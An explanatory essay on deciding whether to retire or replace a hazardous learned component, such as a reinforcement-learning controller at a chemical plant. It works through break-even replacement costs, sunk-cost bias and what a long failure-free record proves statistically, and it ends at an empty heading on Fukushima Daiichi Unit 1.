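# Deciding whether to retire a hazardous learned component when replacing it is costly

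## What exactly is being decided?

Many technical systems contain a part that could fail disastrously but never has. The organisation that runs the part (the operator) must decide from time to time whether to keep using it, which is difficult when a safer replacement would be expensive. Refineries that use hydrofluoric acid have faced this decision, as have airlines that flew the MD-11, a three-engined freighter. It also arises for software that learns its behaviour from data. Operators can use risk analysis to describe what could go wrong, and economics to compare a certain cost today with an uncertain loss later.

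A component here is a part of a larger system that the operator can remove or replace separately, such as a machine, a process or a piece of software. A catastrophe is a failure that nobody can undo and that does far more harm than the component is worth in a year. A pump leak that happens twice a year and costs a little each time is not a catastrophe, and after a few years the operator knows roughly how often to expect a leak. The operator cannot learn the rate of catastrophes this way, because it wants to avoid even the first one. To retire a component is to stop using it, whether or not the operator replaces it.

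### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a source of danger. Risk also includes how likely that danger is to cause harm and how much harm it would do. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of crossing an ocean. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing in a liner carries little because the liner is a safeguard. Their informal equation is risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. In *Hazard and Risk*, Ireland's Health and Safety Authority gives the example of a barrier around a water spill, which leaves the floor as slippery as before but means that few people will slip on it.

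Kaplan and Garrick break risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers gives a scenario, its probability and the amount of damage, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets. The hazard is the same list without the probabilities. Two engineers can therefore agree on every entry in the hazard list and still disagree about whether to retire the component, because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios.

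How people judge a risk depends on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not. An operator with a clean record may likewise be unaware of a hazard, or there may be no hazard, and the operator can't tell which from the record alone.

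Most of these decisions depend on the failure probability, the chance of a catastrophe at one site in one year. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is counted from repeated trials, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. A catastrophe that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero, but few engineers would use zero as their estimate. They have to form a probability from whatever evidence they have, and others can dispute it.

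### What makes a component learned

In ordinary control software, an engineer writes the rules. A heating system switches on below 19 degrees because someone wrote that instruction, and anyone can look it up. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data.

One example is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level while the column uses as much waste heat as possible to save steam. The plant's conventional automation could not handle changes in the weather, according to *"A world's first" is now routine* by Yokogawa, the company that supplied the new controller. Operators therefore set two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports.

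Engineers from the two companies built a simulator of the plant and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour actions that score well. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommended settings and typed in the ones they accepted. From 17 January 2022, the controller operated the valves directly for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. An ENEOS manager now says the controller has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article in which they appear.

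No one wrote rules for how the controller should move the valves. Plant staff told Yokogawa that it sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of, and that during the first 35 days nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could switch it off. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a typical machine-learning system's behaviour depends on "inscrutable weights", numbers adjusted by an optimisation procedure, rather than on explicit instructions like those in a conventional program. Engineers train and test such a system on particular cases, which gives only limited assurance about the cases they did not try. When they find an error, they struggle to trace it to one part of the system, and a short patch will not make the whole system error-free.

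The Yokkaichi controller is easy to retire. It works within rule-based limits, the plant's older alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block unsafe actions) stay active, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. Doing so would use somewhat more steam and add some work for the operators. The decision is harder for a controller developed in a similar way that could cause a catastrophe and that the plant could not give up so easily.

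### The four choices

The operator can keep the component unchanged, keep it with added safeguards, replace it, or remove it without replacing it.

Keeping the component unchanged costs nothing extra today and leaves the probability of failure where it is, as long as conditions stay the same. If the feedstock, the weather or the neighbouring equipment changes, the probability can rise even though nobody has touched the component. Keeping it is a choice, although it is easy to mistake for not making one. Kaplan and Garrick include inaction among the options that need a risk analysis. An operator that renews a maintenance contract every year without discussion has still chosen to keep the component.

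A safeguard makes a failure less likely or less harmful while the component stays in use. Examples include the limits and interlocks at Yokkaichi and a wall around a tank. Safeguards may not cover the way the component actually fails, or the event that upsets the component may disable them too. Safeguards added late are also limited by earlier design decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They add the example of the internet, whose designers did not have security in mind and whose defences remain incomplete after decades of patches. However, a safeguard is often much cheaper than a replacement, and an operator can usually install it sooner.

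Replacing a component removes the old hazard but introduces whatever hazards the new component has. The changeover is also dangerous, because staff are unfamiliar with the equipment and engineers are still finding its faults. The operator is paying for the difference between two failure probabilities. If the old component has a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and the new one has a 1-in-1,500 chance, replacement removes a third of the risk. The operator could not learn this by studying the old component alone.

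The same care applies to failures that nobody has imagined. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early American analysis of nuclear accidents, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete and that they feared the missing ones. Kaplan and Garrick agree that such lists are incomplete but deny that this is an argument against reactors in particular, because a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They are right, but one analysis may miss more than the other. A replacement that has seen little use may have more unforeseen failures than the existing component, or fewer if its design is simpler.

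Removing a component without replacing it ends the hazard at its source, but can do harm through supply dependence, the reliance of customers or other systems on what the component produces. Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the social cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Coal-fired power stations and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and most of the cost came from additional deaths due to local air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues judged that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. The closures would have done much less damage if enough cleaner capacity had been available, so the case is stronger evidence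 against removal without a good substitute than against retirement in general.

### Three arguments for keeping the component

Operators who want to keep a hazardous component usually argue that it would cost too much to replace, that others depend on it, or that it has never caused a catastrophe. All three claims can be true, but each leaves a question unanswered.

Replacement cost is everything the operator would spend or lose from now on by switching: capital, downtime, testing, retraining and removal of the old equipment. It excludes money already spent. A company that spent $50 million developing its controller has spent that money whether or not it replaces the controller. Excluding past spending does not settle how the replacement cost compares with the loss that replacement would prevent. Whether $30 million is too much depends on how far the replacement would reduce the risk. A high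 replacement cost is also no reason to reject a cheap safeguard.

Supply dependence is a strong reason against sudden removal, as the German figures suggest. It is a much weaker reason against replacement, since an operator with several sites can convert them one at a time and keep the others running. Whoever decides has to ask how long the shortfall would last and who else could cover it. People who argue from dependence tend to leave out that a catastrophe would also interrupt the supply, at an unplanned time and with no substitute arranged.

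In practice, the most persuasive argument for keeping a component is probably that it has run without a catastrophe. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the reliability of their current control model is 100%. That may be a fair description of the past, but it leaves open what failure probability such a record rules out. Ten years without a catastrophe at one plant are likely whether catastrophes happen once a century on average or once in ten thousand years, and an operator would want to treat those two components very differently.

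### A worked example

We can put numbers on these questions with an invented case. A company runs 20 chemical plants, all using the same learned controller. The plants have run for 10 years without a catastrophe.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Plants with the same controller | 20 |
| Years of operation | 10 |
| Safe record | 200 plant-years |
| Replacement cost | $30 million a plant |
| Loss from a catastrophe at one plant | $3 billion |
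| Discount rate | 5% a year |

A plant-year is one plant running for one year, so the safe record of 20 plants over 10 years is 200 plant-years. Replacing the controller at all 20 plants would cost $600 million. The $3 billion figure covers all the harm from a catastrophe at one plant, whoever suffers it. Because the 20 controllers are copies, they may also have a shared flaw, a defect in all of them that could make several fail in the same conditions.

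To compare the replacement cost with the catastrophe, the company needs the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, although in any actual year the company would lose either nothing or $1 million. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses this product as its main measure of risk but warns that a single figure cannot show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones. Kaplan and Garrick object more firmly, arguing that risk is probability *and* consequence, and that multiplying the two treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as the same thing.

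The other tool is discounting, which converts future sums into their value today. It divides a sum due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 5%, a $3 billion loss ten years from now counts as about $1.84 billion.

Governments disagree about the right discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets 3.5% for the first 30 years of British public projects, after removing general inflation. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, recommends 3%. OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% in the accounts described in its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, so a cost of $200 million one year later counts as $187 million. The 5% in the example lies between the British and American rates.

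A higher discount rate favours keeping the old controller because it shrinks the value of losses avoided in later years but not the cost of the replacement, which the company pays now. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%, so harm ten years away keeps 86% of its weight, compared with 71% at its standard rate. For simplicity, the example applies 5% to everything.

The table is missing the failure probabilities of the controller and its replacement. The company can get the replacement cost from a supplier's quotation and use the plant's size and the number of people living nearby to estimate the damage from a failure, but it has no comparable source for these probabilities.

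## At what failure probability does replacement pay for itself?

The company in the example can start without knowing how likely its controller is to fail. It can calculate how much a replacement must reduce the failure probability to be worth $30 million a plant, then judge whether the new controller is likely to achieve that. The break-even probability is the reduction at which the saving equals the cost.

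### Deriving the rule

If the old controller's yearly failure probability is *h*, the new one's is *h'*, and a catastrophe causes a loss *L*, the expected loss is *hL* a year with the old controller and *h'L* with the new one. Switching therefore saves (*h* − *h'*)*L* a year on average. It also saves *m* a year in running costs, where *m* is negative if the new controller is more expensive to run.

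The company pays the replacement cost *K* only once, so it needs a way to compare *K* with a yearly saving. Someone who wants to draw $1.5 million a year forever from an account that pays 5% interest has to deposit $30 million. In the same way, paying *K* today is equivalent to paying *rK* every year forever, where *r* is the discount rate. If the new controller will last for many decades, replacement pays when

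(*h* − *h'*)*L* + *m* > *rK*

and the break-even probability is (*rK* − *m*) / *L*.

Suppose the two controllers cost the same to run, so *m* is zero, and *rK* is 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million a year. Dividing by $3 billion gives a break-even probability of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, a year. The answer is the same for one plant or all 20, because the cost and the expected saving are both proportional to the number of plants.

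The break-even figure refers to the reduction in failure probability, so a dangerous old controller does not by itself justify a replacement. In the earlier example, the old controller's failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and the new one's is 1 in 1,500, a reduction of 1 in 3,000. That reduction saves $1 million a year on average, less than the $1.5 million the replacement costs, even though the old controller's failure probability is twice the break-even figure.

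The formula also assumes that the saving continues forever, but a catastrophe might close the plant permanently and end it. With probabilities this small, accounting for that changes the result by only about 1%.

Replacing a component early can be worthwhile even if it is due to retire soon. Suppose the company will have to replace the controller in five years anyway. Replacing it now means spending $30 million today instead of $30 million in five years, which is worth $23.5 million today. The extra cost is about $6.5 million, in return for five years of lower risk. A saving of $1.5 million a year for five years is also worth about $6.5 million today. The break-even probability is therefore still 1 in 2,000, because the protection and the extra cost shrink by the same proportion.

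The break-even probability depends on running costs. It falls to 1 in 3,000 if the new controller saves $500,000 a year, and rises to 1 in 1,500 if the controller costs $500,000 a year more to run. Higher running costs may be common when replacing learned components, since operators often adopt them to save money. At Yokkaichi, for example, going back to conventional control would use more steam. A replacement that saves more than $1.5 million a year in running costs would pay for itself even if it made the plant no safer.

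The break-even probability also depends on the discount rate. It is about 1 in 3,300 at the 3% that Freeman and Groom recommend for British public projects, and about 1 in 1,400 at the 7% in OIRA's accounts. If the true reduction in failure probability lay between those figures, two analysts who agree on every fact about the controller could therefore disagree about replacing it.

### Shorter lives and dangerous changeovers

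If the new controller lasts only 20 years, the company has to recover its $30 million in that time. The yearly cost is then given by the formula for repaying a loan in equal instalments, *rK* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), where *n* is the lifetime in years. For 20 years, this is about $2.4 million a year, which raises the break-even probability to about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

The risk of the changeover also adds to the cost of replacement. If switching controllers has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.5% of $3 billion, or $15 million. This loss belongs in *K* because the company incurs it only by switching. *K* then rises to $45 million, and the break-even probability for a long-lived controller rises to 0.00075.

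| Replacement | Yearly cost per plant | Break-even probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | $1.5 million | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Lasts 20 years | $2.4 million | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Long-lived, with changeover risk | $2.25 million | 0.00075 | 1 in 1,330 |
| Lasts 20 years, with changeover risk | $3.6 million | 0.0012 | 1 in 830 |

A 0.5% chance of failure during the changeover equals the risk of running for ten years at 1 in 2,000 a year, so leaving it out of the calculation would be a serious mistake. The company can reduce this risk by shutting the plant during the switch or by testing the new controller alongside the old one. Each 0.1 percentage point reduction is worth $3 million, so a few extra days of downtime could cost less than the risk reduction is worth.

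### Comparing replacement with a safeguard

The same rule applies to safeguards. Suppose an automatic shutdown system costs $2 million a plant and lasts for decades. At 5% interest, it costs $100,000 a year, so it pays for itself if it reduces the annual probability of failure by more than 1 in 30,000.

A good safeguard also weakens the case for replacement. If the old controller has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new one would be almost perfectly safe, replacement would save about $3 million a year in expected losses, twice what it costs. But if the shutdown system halves the old controller's failure probability, replacement would save only $1.5 million a year and at best break even. A company should therefore compare each option with the best of the less expensive ones, because comparing the new controller only with the unprotected old one would miss this effect.

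### Money already spent

*K* excludes money already spent (sunk costs) because it is the same whichever controller the company chooses. If the old controller saves steam, however, that saving belongs in *m*, and if the company can sell the old equipment, the sale price reduces *K*.

People often count sunk costs anyway. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe an experiment with season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. The ticket seller charged some buyers the full $15 and gave others, chosen at random, a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. All the buyers held the same tickets, so the price should have made no difference. The effect was modest, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

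Arkes and Blumer found larger effects with questionnaires. They asked students to imagine running an airline that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor was already selling a better one. When the airline had already spent most of a $10 million budget on the project, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it, compared with 10 of 60 who chose to start it when nothing had been spent.

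Another of their questions is closer to the decision about the controller. The students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. The press was 50% faster than their current one and cost half as much to run. When told the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the press. When told it had just spent the $200,000 on a new press, only 43 of 81 did. Some of those who refused explained that they already had a good, new, expensive press. An operator that has recently paid for a learned controller could easily reason the same way.

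Sunk costs may also distort the estimates that go into the rule. In another version of the radar question, students who had already put money into the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, staff who built a controller may be poor judges of how likely it is to fail. Training in economics did not seem to help, as students who had covered sunk costs in class that semester did no better on a similar question.

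People may be more reluctant to give up on a decision they made themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a manager dividing money between two product lines. Some chose which line received the first investment, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They then saw how both lines had performed over the next five years and divided a second sum. The students put the most money into a failing line when they had chosen it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

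Later studies have given mixed results. *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Participants gave more money to whichever line was doing well. However, Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing, and the 2021 study left that step out. Writing a justification might be part of what commits people to a decision. A larger project, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result. *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) also found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and it had lost money.

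The questionnaire results also may not hold when real money is at stake. In *Sunk Cost in Investment Decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) reproduced the usual sunk cost bias with hypothetical questions. When their participants could win or lose real money, the bias reversed, and people who had invested more at first were less likely to continue.

The best evidence here comes from companies. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more through no choice of its own. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these accidental changes in cost later sold the acquired business at a rate 8% to 9% lower than buyers at the 25th percentile. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition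 was still in office.

Firms therefore do seem to let money they cannot recover influence their decisions, though much less than students answering questionnaires do. An effect of that size would matter mainly when a decision is close. Given Guenzel's result, an inexpensive precaution would be to have someone who did not choose the old controller estimate the costs and probabilities.

### When age is a reason to replace

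Operators often replace parts because they are old. In *Mathematical Theory of Reliability* (1965), Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan analysed a policy called age replacement, in which an operator replaces a part when it fails or reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. They showed that, even though a planned replacement costs less than a failure, replacing a part early with an identical new one saves money only if the failure rate rises with age.

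Suppose a pump costs $1,000 to replace on schedule and $10,000 if it fails in service, and has a 1% chance of failing in any month, however old it is. If the operator waits for each pump to fail, one fails every 100 months on average, which costs $100 a month. Replacing every pump that reaches 12 months doesn't reduce the failure rate, because a new pump is as likely to fail next month as an old one. The scheduled replacements only add to the cost, raising it to about $178 a month.

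The operator would do even worse if new pumps had manufacturing defects that showed up in their first weeks. If pumps wear out with age, a new one is less likely to fail than an old one, but the failure rate has to rise fast enough for the avoided failures to cover the cost of replacing pumps that still work.

In the break-even rule, *h'* for an identical replacement is the failure probability of a new part. If age makes no difference, *h* and *h'* are equal and the replacement achieves nothing. This is normally the case for software, which does not wear out. Installing a fresh copy of a ten-year-old controller would not change its behaviour. A learned controller's failure probability can still rise through drift, a change in operating conditions that makes past performance a poorer guide to the future, but a fresh copy would face the new conditions too. The company needs a different controller,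 or at least a retrained one, to reduce the risk.

### Inferring costs from decisions

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. Waiting postponed paying for a new engine by another month but meant higher running costs and a greater chance of a breakdown on the road.

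Rust used ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses to work out which costs would make Zurcher's choices the most sensible ones. This let him estimate costs that were not in any account book, including the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down with passengers on board.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher considered future costs. He compared a manager who considered only the current month's costs with one who gave each month 99.99% of the weight of the month before, and concluded that the data clearly ruled out the short-sighted manager. But the p-value was 0.053, as Ferrall (2021) notes in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the manager were short-sighted, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. When Ferrall corrected data-handling errors, the p-value rose to 0.078. He describes the changes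 as modest in the notes to his replication data, but the evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is weaker than Rust's wording suggests.

In the controller example, a short-sighted company that compared the full $30 million cost with a single year's saving would replace the controller only if doing so reduced the failure probability by more than 1 in 100. This is 20 times the break-even figure for a long-lived replacement.

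Rust's method also applies to the controller. If the company keeps the old controller when a nearly perfect replacement is available for $30 million, it is acting as if the old one's failure probability were below 1 in 2,000. If its own engineers put the probability at 1 in 500, the decision makes sense only if the company values a catastrophe at less than $750 million. The company may have made a mistake, or it may expect other people to bear most of the $3 billion loss. Managers do not always give much weight to harm outside the firm. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise in which none of the 57 groups playing the standard version would withdraw a dangerous drug from sale.

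This kind of inference shows what an operator believes or cares about, but the operator may be wrong. Zurcher could correct his beliefs because he saw engines fail. The company has had little chance to do the same, because at the break-even probability its 20 plants together would average one catastrophe every 100 years, and they have been running for ten.

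## What does a long safe record prove?

If a new controller would be almost perfectly safe, replacing the old one is worth the cost when the old one's chance of failure is above 1 in 2,000 a year. At that failure rate, the company had about a 90% chance of getting through its 200 plant-years without a catastrophe. If the old controller were five times safer, the chance would be 98%, so a clean record barely helps an engineer tell the two cases apart.

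### The rule of three

Statisticians usually approach a clean record by asking which failure probabilities would have made it surprising. If each plant has the same failure probability *h* every year, and one year's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of *n* clean plant-years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. For small *h* this is very close to *e*^(−*hn*). Setting it equal to 5% gives *hn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

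*h* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If the annual failure probability were above 3/*n*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* plant-years would be more than 95%, so 3/*n* is called the 95% upper bound. For 200 plant-years the bound is 1.5% a year, 30 times the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. To lower the bound to the break-even probability, the company would need 6,000 plant-years without a catastrophe, which would take its 20 plants 300 years.

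This bound means only that if *h* were higher than 1.5%, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true value could be 1%, or zero. The bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that *h* is below 1.5%, although it is easy to misread it that way.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the distance by this method as 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate.

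Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

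Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common ones appear first, leaving the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare would have had a 4% chance of appearing in the company's 200 plant-years. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program's repair history and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

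### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three uses only the record. Engineers usually know more, such as how the controller was tested and what would have to go wrong for it to cause an explosion. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record. The engineer begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of *h*, and increases the probability of the values that made the record more likely. The result is the posterior.

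A convenient prior for a failure rate is the gamma distribution, which has two settings, a shape *a* and a rate *b*. They work like an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in *b* plant-years, so the prior average is *a*/*b*. After *n* clean plant-years, the engineer adds *n* to the imaginary years, and the average becomes

*a* / (*b* + *n*)

Suppose two of the company's engineers choose different priors. One uses a flat prior (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The other has studied the plant's interlocks and chooses *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1,000, which gives an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. Both then update on the same 200 clean plant-years.

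| After 200 clean plant-years | Flat prior | Confident prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 0.5% a year | 0.008% a year |
| Expected loss at one plant | $15 million a year | $250,000 a year |
| Chance that *h* is below 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 95% |
| Chance of a catastrophe at the 20 plants in the next 10 years | 50% | 1.5% |
| Decision | Replace | Keep |

Both engineers have done the arithmetic correctly, but because a replacement costs the equivalent of $1.5 million a year, the first would replace the controller and the second would keep it.

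Ten years of safe operation at 20 plants give the second engineer only slightly more reason to keep the controller. Before seeing the record, this engineer expected a loss of $300,000 a year and was already 94% sure that *h* was below the break-even figure. The record raised that only to 95%, so the board should be asking about the interlocks instead.

A flat prior is a strong and rather pessimistic assumption, even if an engineer chooses it to let the data determine the result. It treats a failure probability between 10% and 20% a year as just as plausible as one between zero and 10%, and nobody who believed that about a chemical plant would open it.

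Littlewood and Strigini used the same prior to represent complete ignorance and found that after any period without failure, the system has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. An assessor with no other knowledge who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours. In another of their examples, the assessor wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, and so has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. They accept that such beliefs can be justified, but insist on a scientific foundation for them.

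A supplier's reputation is weak evidence by itself. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next project will not succeed. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted way to measure the resemblance.

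### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

The second engineer had good reasons for thinking the controller safe, but probably none for choosing a shape of exactly 0.1. Few people could defend a probability for every possible value of *h*, but more might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 200,000". Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and some lead to much more comforting conclusions than others.

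Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by using the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that agree with the statement. When no failures have occurred and the question is how confident to be that *h* is below some limit, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at 1 in 200,000, the highest value the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, where a bad controller is hardest to detect.

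For the company, the limit is the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. Suppose an engineer starts out 90% confident that *h* is at most 1 in 200,000. After 200 clean plant-years, the engineer can claim 91% confidence that *h* is below the limit. Reaching 95% would take about 1,500 clean plant-years. That is a quarter of the 6,000 that the rule of three requires, but it would still take 20 plants 75 years.

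Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. They assumed that engineers were aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and calculated how far it must travel without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical method gives 275 million miles. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the engineers have met their goal, the distance falls to 69 million miles, but if the assessor is only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million. Ignoring prior knowledge can therefore make the test too strict or too lenient, depending on what that knowledge is.

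Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to predictions about future use. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a piece of safety software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 tasks in a row without a failure are enough. When Salako and Muhammad kept only a few of the flat prior's probabilities and used the worst prior that agreed with them, the requirement rose to 46,861 tasks, about ten times as many. An assessor who picks the flat prior for convenience is relying on unjustified details of that prior, which in this case account for most of the apparent assurance.

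Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about one measure of safety can be too optimistic about another. An assessor therefore cannot use one pessimistic prior for every measure.

### The chance that there is no fault at all

Some systems are simple enough that they may contain no fault that could cause a catastrophe. This matters for long-term use, because a component with even a tiny failure probability will fail if it runs for long enough. Salako and Muhammad show that the longer the software is to be used, the closer its guaranteed chance of running without a failure falls to the probability that it has no faults. Someone who wants a component to run safely for a very long time is therefore relying mainly on that probability.

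Good engineering practices, such as reviewing code and proving that a program meets its specification, can remove faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that such work is evidence for a "probability of perfection" but does not show that a failure rate is below any particular figure.

In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, an assessor who sees a single failure must give up the belief that the software is faultless, along with any confidence based on that belief. If the assessor had no other defensible beliefs about how rarely the software fails, no later run of successes, however long, can restore a useful guarantee.

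It is harder to claim that a learned component is faultless. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow that the protection software of a nuclear reactor, which can be very simple, may be faultless. They do not allow this for driverless cars, whose software uses machine learning to perform a complicated task.

### When the trials are not independent

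The calculations so far assume that each plant-year is an independent trial, but the plants may share a supplier, a maintenance contractor or a mild decade of weather. If the 20 plants operated in such similar conditions that they always failed or survived together, the company would have observed 10 independent trials instead of 200, and the 95% upper bound would be about 26% a year. Most fleets fall between these extremes, although those running identical copies of one controller may be closer to always failing together than their owners suppose.

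Salako and Zhao found that a long run of clean tests can lower confidence in a system when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. They consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to claim the easier target of once in 10,000. The assessor also suspects that one success makes the next more likely. Under the worst prior that fits these beliefs, confidence in the claim rises over the first clean tests, then falls towards zero as more clean tests follow.

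If the tests are independent, even a small failure probability should eventually produce a failure, so a very long clean run is hard to explain. Linked tests can explain a run of any length, since the test cases might all be easy or the program that checks the answers might be missing failures. The longer the run, the more plausible these explanations become compared with independent tests and a small failure probability.

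Two things can prevent this loss of confidence. The first is the possibility that the system is faultless. A clean run may then simply reflect the absence of faults, so confidence levels off instead of collapsing. Salako and Zhao's formula implies that an assessor who assigns a 70% probability to the system being faultless and 10% to the tests being linked can never become much more than 87.5% confident. The second is a few scattered failures, which show that the tests can produce different results. The practical remedy is to find out whether the tests were easy and whether the checking works, which more of the same testing cannot show.

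### When conditions change

Drift weakens a record even if the trials were independent. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it matches a human driver there. The company now wants to use it in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million.

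The last figure is more than twice the one needed in the first city. The assessor had strong evidence that the engineers had met their safety goal in the first city, but the claim about the second depends on only a fairly confident opinion about how the two cities compare. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the old city. A company that retrains its controller every year therefore has a weak case if it cites the full ten-year record, unless it can show that each version was at least as safe as the last.

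### What the record leaves out

A count of catastrophes also leaves out near misses, so a plant that was never in danger can have the same count as one that avoided disaster several times by luck.

Records of catastrophic failure also tend to be clean because makers usually redesign a robot after it fails catastrophically, and the data on the old design no longer apply. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that engineers effectively collect only failure-free data for such events, and that standard methods then give estimates that are far too optimistic. By the same reasoning, most hazardous components still in service will have a clean record, including some of the dangerous ones.

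Anyone who cites a safety record has to choose which plants to count. The company could cite its own 200 plant-years, while its supplier might add every other plant that uses similar controllers. A critic could count all automated chemical plants, including those that have had explosions. A larger group gives more data, but its controllers have less in common with the one in question. It is safer to choose the group before counting its failures.

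### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

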